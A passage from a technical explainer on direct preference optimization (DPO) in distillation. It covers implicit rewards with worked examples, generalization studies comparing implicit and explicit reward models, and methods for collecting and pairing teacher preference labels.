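Subtracting β log Z(x) removes all information about how good the responses to a prompt are overall. Suppose a second, harder prompt has the same reference probabilities but rewards of −10, −9 and −8. The implicit rewards of the best policy are again −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The best answer to the hard prompt gets the same score as the best answer to the easy one, although its true reward is 10 lower. Implicit rewards can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but not to different prompts.

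An explicit reward model has a similar ambiguity, because its loss also depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier researchers normalized their reward models' scores to average zero for each prompt. They also interpret β log Z(x) as the "soft value" of the prompt under the reference model, which is roughly the expected score for that prompt. Reinforcement learning needs such an estimate to keep its updates from becoming too noisy, and PPO trains a value model to provide it. The implicit reward already has the soft value subtracted.

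Averages of the implicit reward can also mislead. The average over responses sampled from the student equals β D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), which is 0.323 in the example with β = 1. A high average on a prompt therefore shows that the student has moved far from the reference model there, but not whether its answers have improved.

Margins don't have this problem, because any offset cancels. A margin of 0.6 implies a preference probability of about 65% whatever the prompt, so it makes sense to average margins over a dataset.

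The reference model is needed even for ranking. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, sets π_ref to 1 if the reference model is unavailable. The score then depends only on the student's log-probability, which brings back the effects of length and phrasing that the ratio largely removes. β does not affect how a finished model ranks responses, since it multiplies every score by the same positive number.

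### One pair, worked through

Take a single preference pair and β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log-probability | −120 | −100 |
| Student's log-probability | −118 | −104 |
| Change | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The loss is −log σ(0.6) ≈ 0.44, down from 0.69 before training, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35, down from 0.5. The chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as correctly ranked.

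The student still gives the rejected response a log-probability 14 higher than the chosen one, which makes it about 1.2 million times as likely. Under the reference model, it was about 485 million times as likely. Training has reduced this ratio by a factor of about 400, and the implicit reward measures that reduction.

The student would have to close the initial gap of 20 to make the two responses equally likely. The margin would then be 2 and the gradient weight only 0.12, so the pair would have lost most of its influence on training before the order changed.

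Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Before training every pair is a tie, so accuracy starts at 50% if ties count as half. Accuracy can reach 100% while the student still gives every rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. A pair can also count as correct when both responses have become less likely, a common problem in DPO training called likelihood displacement. For example, if the student's log-probabilities were −125 for the chosen response and −115 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards would be −0.5 and −1.5, and the margin would be 1.

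### Ranking responses and writing them

Gu and colleagues object that the DPO reward generally doesn't match the probability distribution the model uses to generate text. They prefer to use the average log-probability per token as the reward, with no reference model, because the model is then likely to generate the responses that get a high reward.

The worked pair shows that they are right about the mismatch. Whether it is a defect is another matter. The definition of the implicit reward rearranges to

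log π_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r̂_θ(x, y)/β

What the student writes therefore depends on both the implicit reward and the probabilities the reference model assigns to responses. The same is true of the optimal policy in RLHF, where the reward model's scores need not match the probabilities of the responses. The objection works better as a warning against using reward accuracy to predict what the student will write.

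The average log-probability doesn't fully match how likely the student is to generate a response either, because sampling depends on the total log-probability. If the chosen response in the worked pair has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the student's averages are −0.79 and −1.30 per token. The chosen response scores higher, but the student is still 1.2 million times as likely to write the rejected one.

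Gu and colleagues' experiments give the objection limited support. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability as the student's reward, beat DPO by about 1.2 points in length-controlled win rate with Gemma 2 models and 1.3 points with Llama 3 models. Their own method did better still, but most of its gain came from a correction to the teacher's scores. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma student improved from 39.5% to 41.6% without the correction and to 49.6% with it. The correction mixes in the teacher's answers to multiple-choice questions about which response is best, so these figures are weak evidence about which reward suits the student.

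A model can be very good at ranking responses and still be unable to write a correct one. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B on prompts that each described a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along the lines that visits every point exactly once, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. Such a cycle is easy to check but is believed to be very hard to find in general. On unseen graphs, the model's implicit reward ranked the correct response higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Yet the same model never produced a Hamiltonian cycle when asked to write one, even for the graphs in its training data.

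They also prove that this can happen in general. A policy's implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the new policy's implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly while the policy produces a correct answer less than once in a trillion attempts.

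### How well the implicit reward scores unseen responses

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same model, train on the same pairs with the same loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. The explicit model computes it with an extra layer applied to the hidden representation of the prompt and response, a list of numbers that the network produces before its last layer. The implicit model computes it from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

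Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using one of three preference datasets in each run. They then tested each trained model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

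On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit reward models did equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on average and up to 7 points lower in some cases. For instance, with Mistral-7B trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, the implicit reward scored 70.7% and the explicit one 72.3% on similar pairs, but 63.2% and 68.1% on the other datasets.

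The other datasets differed from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts of the training dataset but had Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second test resembles distillation when the student's responses change during training and no longer look like those in the original pairs.

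These models are now old, but *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, shows a similar pattern. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, a DPO-trained chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, averages 55.4. An explicit reward model built on the Llama model of the same size averages 68.0, and the best of Skywork's explicit models averages 70.0. This comparison is less controlled than Lin and colleagues', because the models had different training data and Tulu 3's developers built it to answer questions, not to score answers.

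### The role of individual tokens

One explanation for the gap was that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is evidence against this, since the model learned to recognize correct routes without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues propose instead that the implicit reward depends too much on the exact tokens in a response.

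They analyse how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

⟨ h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩

Here h is the hidden representation, x̄ and ȳ are the other prompt and response, and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in a similar direction. The other response gains reward if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains reward too.

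For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the other response and one in a training response. For the chosen response, each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ_v p(v) q(v)

In this formula, a is the token in the other response and b is the token in the chosen one. The student's next-token distributions are p at b's position and q at a's position, and 1[a = b] equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose both distributions give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1, and the chosen response has "yes". The last term is then 0.42. If the other response also has "yes", ρ is 0.42 and training raises its reward. If it has "sure", ρ is −0.48 and training lowers its reward. If it has "no", ρ is −0.18, so training lowers its reward less than with "sure", even though "sure" is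 closer in meaning to "yes". This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's probability takes the most from its most likely alternatives.

The effect is easiest to see when every response is a single token. The difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, so a training step changes only the last-layer weights of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training keep the same relative probability, so the implicit reward gives them equal scores and its accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good from bad responses.

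In a small experiment without these simplifications, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, and trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model still scored 100%, but the implicit one scored about 2%. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The experiment is an extreme case because it used only eight distinct responses, and real preference data are much more varied.

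They then trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (mathematics). They tested the models on pairs similar to the training data, pairs with similar content but different wording, and pairs from another subject area. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 produced the different wordings by paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French and Spanish.

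| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The large gap in the fifth row fits the explanation well. So does the gap on similar UltraFeedback pairs, because unseen chat responses express familiar kinds of content in new words. The researchers also tested two other possible causes, and neither accounted for the gap. They trained explicit models on the representations of every token in the response, not only the last, and they trained implicit models without a reference model.

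Surprisingly, the implicit reward was almost 10 points better in the third row. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, and the result may not be general. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B models, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% on a set of reasoning pairs with the explicit reward and only 71.7% with the implicit one. The two studies' results also differ on similar pairs, where Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap. Lin and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each kind of reward model, so settings may explain part of the difference. Both studies support the conclusion that the implicit reward is less reliable when the responses come from a new source or use different words.

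### A poor scorer can be a good policy

These accuracies measure how well a model ranks finished responses, mostly ones that other models wrote, rather than how well the student writes. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B model had a weaker implicit reward than the matching explicit reward model, yet DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.9% to 10.1%. The Hamiltonian cycle model, by contrast, was excellent at scoring answers but couldn't write a single correct one.

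Razin and colleagues also distinguish how accurately a model ranks responses from how good its own responses are. A comparison of DPO with RLHF compares two policies, and the RLHF policy also depends on how well reinforcement learning optimizes the explicit reward. They suggest that dependence on exact tokens may contribute to DPO's weaker results in some of those comparisons, but their experiments test only the rankings. In distillation, a student's low reward accuracy on pairs from other models is therefore a reason to examine the student's own responses, but it is not enough to conclude that the student learned little from the teacher.

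### Labelling new pairs with the implicit reward

After DPO training, the student and the reference model together can label new pairs, which requires only computing log-probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this to continue training without a teacher or any other outside judge. They started from Zephyr and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback.

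In each round, the current model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. The researchers scored these with the implicit reward, took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and ran DPO on the new pairs. The model from the start of the round served as the new reference model.

When used directly, the implicit reward strongly favoured long responses, and the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty of α times the response's length and searched for the α that brought the average length difference close to zero. They also mixed in pairs from the original dataset to keep errors in the new labels from building up.

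After two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and the Llama model's rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Starting from the same models, two more rounds of DPO on only the original pairs reduced Zephyr's win rate to 5.0% and raised the Llama model's to only 21.0%. The length penalty was crucial in the first round with Zephyr, where training on only new pairs gave a win rate of 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Mixing in original pairs made little difference in that round when the penalty was used.

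Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the model's own responses, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. An explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%, though with only 500 test pairs its gap with the implicit reward could be chance. The task was easier for the implicit reward than in Lin and colleagues' study, because the responses came from the model itself and the prompts from its training data, which may be why the result appears to be the opposite of theirs.

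Lin and colleagues tried a similar procedure with Gemma-2B on a new set of prompts. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. This suggests that the implicit reward is most useful on prompts close to its training data. Chen and colleagues also saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, and warn that the process can collapse if the first round of DPO went badly. In distillation, relabelling this way reduces calls to the teacher but adds no new information from it.

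Asking the student directly which response is better gives different labels from its implicit reward. In Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a Mistral-7B model's answers as a judge disagreed with its implicit reward on about half of all pairs. This rate of disagreement is expected if either set of labels is random, and the judge's labels probably were, since its accuracy on a standard set of labelled pairs was about 50%. Over three rounds of training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.7% to 14.2% with labels from the implicit reward, but stayed at 10.7% with labels from its answers as a judge. With labels from a strong outside reward model, it rose from 10.2% to 15.9%.

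Zhou and colleagues got the best result by combining the two internal signals. They trained the judge and the implicit reward to agree, and used a pair for DPO only when the two signals agreed on it. The win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Removing the agreement training from the last round lowered the final win rate to 22.7%, and removing the selection of pairs lowered it to 22.4%.

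## Getting preference labels from a teacher

In distillation, the teacher provides the labels. It can rate each response on a scale, pick the better of two, or give a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The labelling method determines how many queries the teacher must answer and which errors end up in the preference pairs.

### Ratings and UltraFeedback

The standard dataset of teacher ratings is UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 63,967 prompts from six public sources and four responses to each prompt, sampled from models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4.

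GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each query covered one of these aspects and contained the user's prompt, all four responses and a description of what each score means. For instruction-following, a 1 means the response is irrelevant and a 5 means it meets every requirement. GPT-4 had to give a written reason with each score. In separate queries, it also wrote a critique of each response and gave the response an overall score from 1 to 10. The ratings took about 256,000 queries, and the critiques took about the same number.

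A single query per prompt can be enough to score several responses. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) put six responses into one query and asked for a score from 0 to 6 for each. A response gets one point if it reads like an answer at all, another if it is relevant, and so on, up to a sixth if it is both entirely correct and concise. Rating responses to the UltraFeedback prompts this way took about 64,000 calls to GPT-4o. Each third of the prompts took five to six hours, or about two hours with calls running in parallel.

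Long queries also cause errors. Tsai and colleagues had to discard replies in which GPT-4o returned fewer scores than there were responses or numbered them inconsistently. Tsai and colleagues also always put GPT-4o's own response last, so any bias the annotator has for or against the last position would affect that response every time. Shuffling the order would turn this bias into random noise.

Rating each response in its own query removes order effects, but the annotator has nothing to compare the response with and may apply the scale differently each time. Cui and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. A reward model trained partly on GPT-4's overall scores, which came from separate queries, predicted human choices on one dataset 62.0% of the time. With the aspect ratings, which came from joint queries, it predicted them 65.2% of the time. This evidence is weak because the difference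 was at most one point on three other datasets, and the two kinds of score measure different things.

Whole-number ratings often produce ties and can reward length. When a user asked about the best time to take vitamin D, GPT-4 rated a two-sentence answer 3 for instruction-following and its own short answer 4, marking both down for lacking detail. Two longer answers tied at 5. One example can't establish a bias, but it shows how a preference for detail can become a preference for length.

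To check GPT-4's labels, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The students agreed with one another about as often, 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with their majority vote 68.6% of the time.

### Choosing between two responses

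A pairwise prompt contains the user's request and two responses, and the teacher picks the better one. Its choice is the preference label, so there are no scores to convert. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six queries, or twelve if each comparison runs in both orders.

Having the teacher judge each pair in both orders is worth the extra query, because a judge can favour a response for its position. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a small model trained to pick the better of two responses, on human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. It was right 72.0% of the time when the better response came first, but only 38.8% of the time when it came second, so it picked the first response in about two-thirds of all cases. SteamSHP is much weaker than a modern teacher, which would probably show a smaller effect. The usual remedy is to average the results from both orders,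 or to drop pairs on which the two answers disagree.

Forced choices also record ties as preferences. When people and models compared responses to the same difficult instructions, people called 17.6% of the comparisons ties, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the teacher rarely declares a tie, many pairs that people consider equally good enter the dataset as clear preferences.

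### Multiple-choice probabilities

A teacher's answer to a multiple-choice question contains more than the letter it picks. Gu and colleagues assign the responses to letters at random, show them all to the teacher, and ask which is best. They then read off the probability that the teacher gives each letter as its next token:

p_sel(y_i) = p(c_i | x, y_1, …, y_n)

Here c_i is the letter assigned to response y_i. With four responses, the probabilities might be 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. One query gives a graded score for every response, and exact ties are very unlikely. Because the letters are assigned at random, a teacher's bias towards the letter A adds noise but doesn't consistently favour one source of responses. However, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities.

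This method was compared with P(True), an older method that asks the teacher whether a single response is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as that response's score. P(True) needs a separate query for each response. In a variant, the teacher also sees all the other responses. The test used about 2,500 pairs that people had ranked.

| Teacher | Method | Agrees with human choice (%) | Prefers longer response (%) |
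|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Multiple choice | 68.2 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | P(True) | 61.3 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | P(True), all responses shown | 67.8 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 63.1 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True), all responses shown | 65.5 | 76 |

Multiple choice agreed with people most often, but its lead over P(True) with all responses shown is less than half a point, which could easily be chance. It also needs only one query, instead of one per response. The low agreement of plain P(True) suggests that the teacher judges better when it can compare responses.

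Gu and colleagues conclude that multiple choice also has a relatively low bias towards longer responses. The table supports this only for Gemma, and only against the P(True) variant that shows all responses. Plain P(True) chose the longer response least often with both teachers. Longer answers are sometimes better, so these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often people preferred the longer response.

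Agreement of 68% is also close to the scores of GPT-4 (69.2%), Llama 3.1 70B (69.1%) and human judges (65.7%) on AlpacaEval's test of judge models.

The format used to get preferences from the teacher also affected the student's performance. When Gu and colleagues replaced multiple choice with P(True) in their distillation method, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student's length-controlled win rate fell by 1.0 point if the teacher's prompt included all the responses and by 5.5 points if it included only one at a time.

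### Turning scores into pairs

Suppose a teacher gives four responses average ratings of 4.75 (A), 4.5 (B), 3.25 (C) and 1.5 (D). These scores rank six pairs of responses, but most DPO datasets include only one of them.

| Rule | Pair | Difference in rating | Responses discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | 3.25 | B and C |
| Best against a random other | A over B, A over C or A over D, each with probability 1/3 | 0.25, 1.5 or 3.25 | the two not drawn |

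Pairing the best response with the worst always gives the clearest pair, but it discards the information that B is almost as good as A and that C is far better than D. Under the random rule, the average score difference is only 1.67. If B is drawn, the label depends on a difference of a quarter of a point, which is one point on one of the four aspects, and the student never learns that D is bad.

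Tunstall and colleagues used the random rule for Zephyr to get more varied pairs and a harder training task. For the chosen response, they took the one with the highest average of the four aspect ratings. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the common version, which instead takes the response with the highest overall score. The two methods can pick different responses.

Hugging Face's collection *preference datasets for dpo* includes a version of UltraFeedback that pairs the chosen response with every rejected one, which would give three pairs in the example. Another version removes the prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. The original UltraFeedback includes those questions, so a student trained on it has seen them before it is tested on them. Two papers that report training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used different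 labels and different prompts.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared rules for choosing preference pairs by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the pairs each rule produced. They used 30 different models to generate 30 responses per prompt. Pairing the best response with the worst raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairing the best response with a random other one raised it by 0.036, and pairing two random responses, with the better one as chosen, raised it by 0.046.

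The two rules in this comparison also differed in pool size. Best against worst pairs were drawn from all 30 responses, while random-other pairs were drawn from only four. With more responses to choose from, the best is usually better and the worst is usually worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites an earlier study that gave both rules the same number of responses and found similar results on several tasks, so pool size probably explains much of the gap. Best against worst added 0.289 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.150 on TruthfulQA, but it lowered the score by 0.016 on instruction-following with checkable requirements.

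Rating all 30 responses to each prompt takes many judge calls. Melikidze and colleagues got a larger average gain, 0.127, while having the judge rate only two responses per prompt. A small reward model, updated as labels came in, chose the two responses it predicted would differ most in quality. With this method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 randomly selected pairs. The method reduced only the labelling work, since all 30 models still had to write their responses.

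A wider score gap between the chosen and rejected responses isn't always better. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected response that scores about two standard deviations below the average, rather than the worst one available. In practice, this means sampling many responses, then using the best as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response.

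Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum difference in rating from one to five points. As the minimum rose, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Each setting had only one run, so the differences in win rate may not be real.

Current practice combines several of these ideas. For LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, the developers had a judge score responses from 1 to 10 and paired the best with the worst (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They broke ties for best at random and kept up to two of the responses tied for worst as rejected responses. They also dropped any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, which is a simple way to stop the student from learning that longer means better.

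### What a hard label loses

A hard label records only which response won, so DPO treats a narrow win the same as a win over a harmful response. In the invented example, A over B and A over D would have the same label, although A is rated 0.25 higher than B and 3.25 higher than D.

Hard labels record which response the teacher prefers but not how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the teacher prefers one response with probability 0.55, the reward difference is log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2, and if the probability is 0.99, the difference is log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. When β is 0.1, a student that matched these preferences would raise the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other by about 2 in the first case and 46 in the second. With hard labels, a larger increase always lowers the loss in both cases.

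Hard labels also omit how good the responses are overall. A pair rated 9 and 7 has the same label as a pair rated 3 and 1, and even the same difference in rating. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found that training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. One can filter pairs by rating before training, but the DPO loss does not use the ratings.

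### How the teacher's errors reach the student

DPO treats every label as correct. If some labels are simply random mistakes, a corrected loss can allow for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one for the case in which each label has the same known probability ε of being the wrong way round:

L_robust = ( (1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w) ) / (1 − 2ε)

L(y_w, y_l) is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled, and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss, averaged over correct and flipped labels, equals the DPO loss on the true labels. When ε = 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero.

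This doesn't help against a consistent bias. A teacher that favours long responses makes most of its mistakes on pairs where the worse response is longer, so no single ε describes its error rate across all pairs. The student can learn this bias as easily as anything else in the labels.

*BA-DPO* (2026) tests whether DPO passes on annotators' biases, using 60 simulated annotators whose biases the researchers set in advance. Four annotators vote on each pair. Some responses end with a name that suggests a gender or race, and the reference model uses each group of names equally often, so any imbalance in the trained model must come from the preference labels. DPO picked up the bias in every setting and with every model tested. A modified loss that estimates and corrects for the annotators' biases removed most of it without moving the model further from the reference than DPO does. The experiment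 is good evidence that DPO passes biases on, but because the annotators were artificial, it doesn't measure how biased real teachers are.

Another approach uses human labels to find the teacher's errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a larger set from a model and adjusts the training for the difference between them. This worked better than mixing the two sets without the adjustment.

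A label that looks like an error can also reflect a choice of values. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from the version of UltraFeedback with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Two general reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to recognize safe responses matched them on only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

The study interprets this as the labels favouring helpfulness at the expense of safety. That is plausible because none of GPT-4's four rating scales was for safety, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations. But on many ordinary questions neither response is unsafe, so the safety scorer's ranking means little. The figure may therefore reflect what UltraFeedback leaves out more than a preference for unsafe answers. Either way, a student trained on these labels learns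 little about safety from them. The developers of LLM-jp-4 addressed this by adding prompts about safety and giving the judge separate instructions for them.

### How much the choice of teacher matters

Tsai and colleagues compared GPT-4o with open-weight annotators. Llama 3.1 70B labelled responses for an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family, and Mistral Large 2 did the same for Mistral 7B.

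Their training method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), uses the DPO loss but is not standard DPO. It runs in three rounds, each with a new third of the UltraFeedback prompts. In every round, the student writes five new responses to each prompt, and the annotator rates them together with a response from a stronger model. A response that scores at least 5 out of 6 can become the chosen response in a pair, with a response that scores at least 2 points lower as the rejected one. If a student response beats the stronger model's, a 1-point difference is enough, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly. Each round also reuses some earlier pairs and uses the student from the start of the round as the reference model.

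The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against two different opponents, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Student | Annotator | Against GPT-4o (%) | Against GPT-4-0613 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none (before training) | 31.7 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.1 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 45.3 | 70.2 |
| Mistral 7B | none (before training) | 6.8 | 18.4 |
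| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 2 | 16.3 | 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 18.4 | 38.2 |

The open-weight annotators produced 62% of the gain that GPT-4o did for Llama and 82% for Mistral. Compared with GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, they produced 45% of the gain for Llama and about the same gain for Mistral.

The comparison probably favours GPT-4o, because the same model labelled the training data and judged the results, and models tend to rate text higher when it resembles their own. The runs may also differ in more than the annotator, since Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the extra response in the open-weight runs. They ran each configuration once, in 2024, with models that are now old. The results are good evidence that an open-weight annotator can provide usable labels, but they give only a rough idea of how much quality is lost by using one.

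The annotator's prompt reserved the highest score for concise answers, but the students' responses still grew longer. With GPT-4o as annotator, the Llama student's average response went from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and the Mistral student's from 1,375 to 7,506. Some of this growth may come from the training loss rather than the ratings.

Gu and colleagues used a method closer to standard DPO, and their results suggest that the teacher can matter much more. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on pairs of its own responses, using a teacher's multiple-choice probabilities to pick the best and worst. The student's length-controlled win rate rose from 27.8% to 31.4% with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, and to 49.4% with labels from Gemma 2 9B, which is nearly the same size as the Llama teacher. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student reached 43.8% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma as its teacher and 51.9%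 with the 27-billion-parameter version.

The 18-point gap between the Llama and Gemma teachers is surprising, because Gemma's agreement with human choices, the usual measure of label quality, was only 2.6 points higher. The gap may be because the win rate corrects for length, and Llama preferred the longer response in 75% of pairs while Gemma did in 65%. Nobody has tested this explanation.

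## Choosing whose responses the teacher compares

The two responses in a preference pair can come from a pool of outside models or from the student. The teacher can also write one response itself, which is then paired with a weaker one, so nobody needs to compare them. The choice of source affects the cost of the data and what the student learns from it.

### Three ways to fill a pair

The teacher can compare responses from a pool of outside models, as in UltraFeedback, so that one dataset can serve many students. These pairs are off-policy because the student wrote none of the responses. The comparisons may not be useful to a student that never makes the mistakes in the rejected responses, or can't yet write anything like the chosen ones.

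To make on-policy pairs, the trainer samples several responses to each prompt from the student and asks the teacher to rank them, so every comparison is between responses the student actually produces. This assumes that the student sometimes writes a good response. If all its attempts at a problem are wrong, the teacher can only pick the least bad one. The teacher also has to evaluate about N × K responses for N prompts with K responses each, as Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*. For 20,000 prompts with eight responses each, that is 160,000 evaluations.

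The remaining option is to use the teacher's own response as the chosen one and a weaker model's response, often the student's, as the rejected one. The teacher writes one response per prompt and does not evaluate any responses. The labels are based on which model wrote each response or, for code and mathematics, on a verifier such as a set of unit tests.

### What DPO learns from two sources

When the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, the best policy under the DPO loss has a simple form. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives it without the Bradley-Terry assumption. Let π_w be the distribution of the chosen responses and π_l that of the rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. The loss is then lowest for

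π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This has the same form as the formula for π*, with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward. What counts is how much more often the chosen source writes a response than the rejected source does, whether or not the response is any good.

The exponent 1/β greatly amplifies small differences between the sources. Suppose two sources write equally good responses, but the chosen source uses bold type in 60% of them and the rejected source in 30%. The odds of bold type are then 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If the reference model uses bold type half the time and β is 1, the best policy uses it 78% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000 to 1, so practically every response has bold type. Real training moves in this direction but stops long before this point.

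*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Its argument uses the case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. The formula then reduces to π = π_w, which means the student matches the source of the chosen responses. With the smaller β that most people use, this limit doesn't apply, and the student can move well beyond that source, which may make its responses better or worse.

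In the paper's experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the student when the rejected ones stayed the same, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This may be because, under the formula, two sets of rejected responses lead to similar policies if they differ only in responses that the chosen source would almost never write. The policy depends much more on how often the rejected source writes something close to a chosen response.

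### Rejects from the student or from a smaller model

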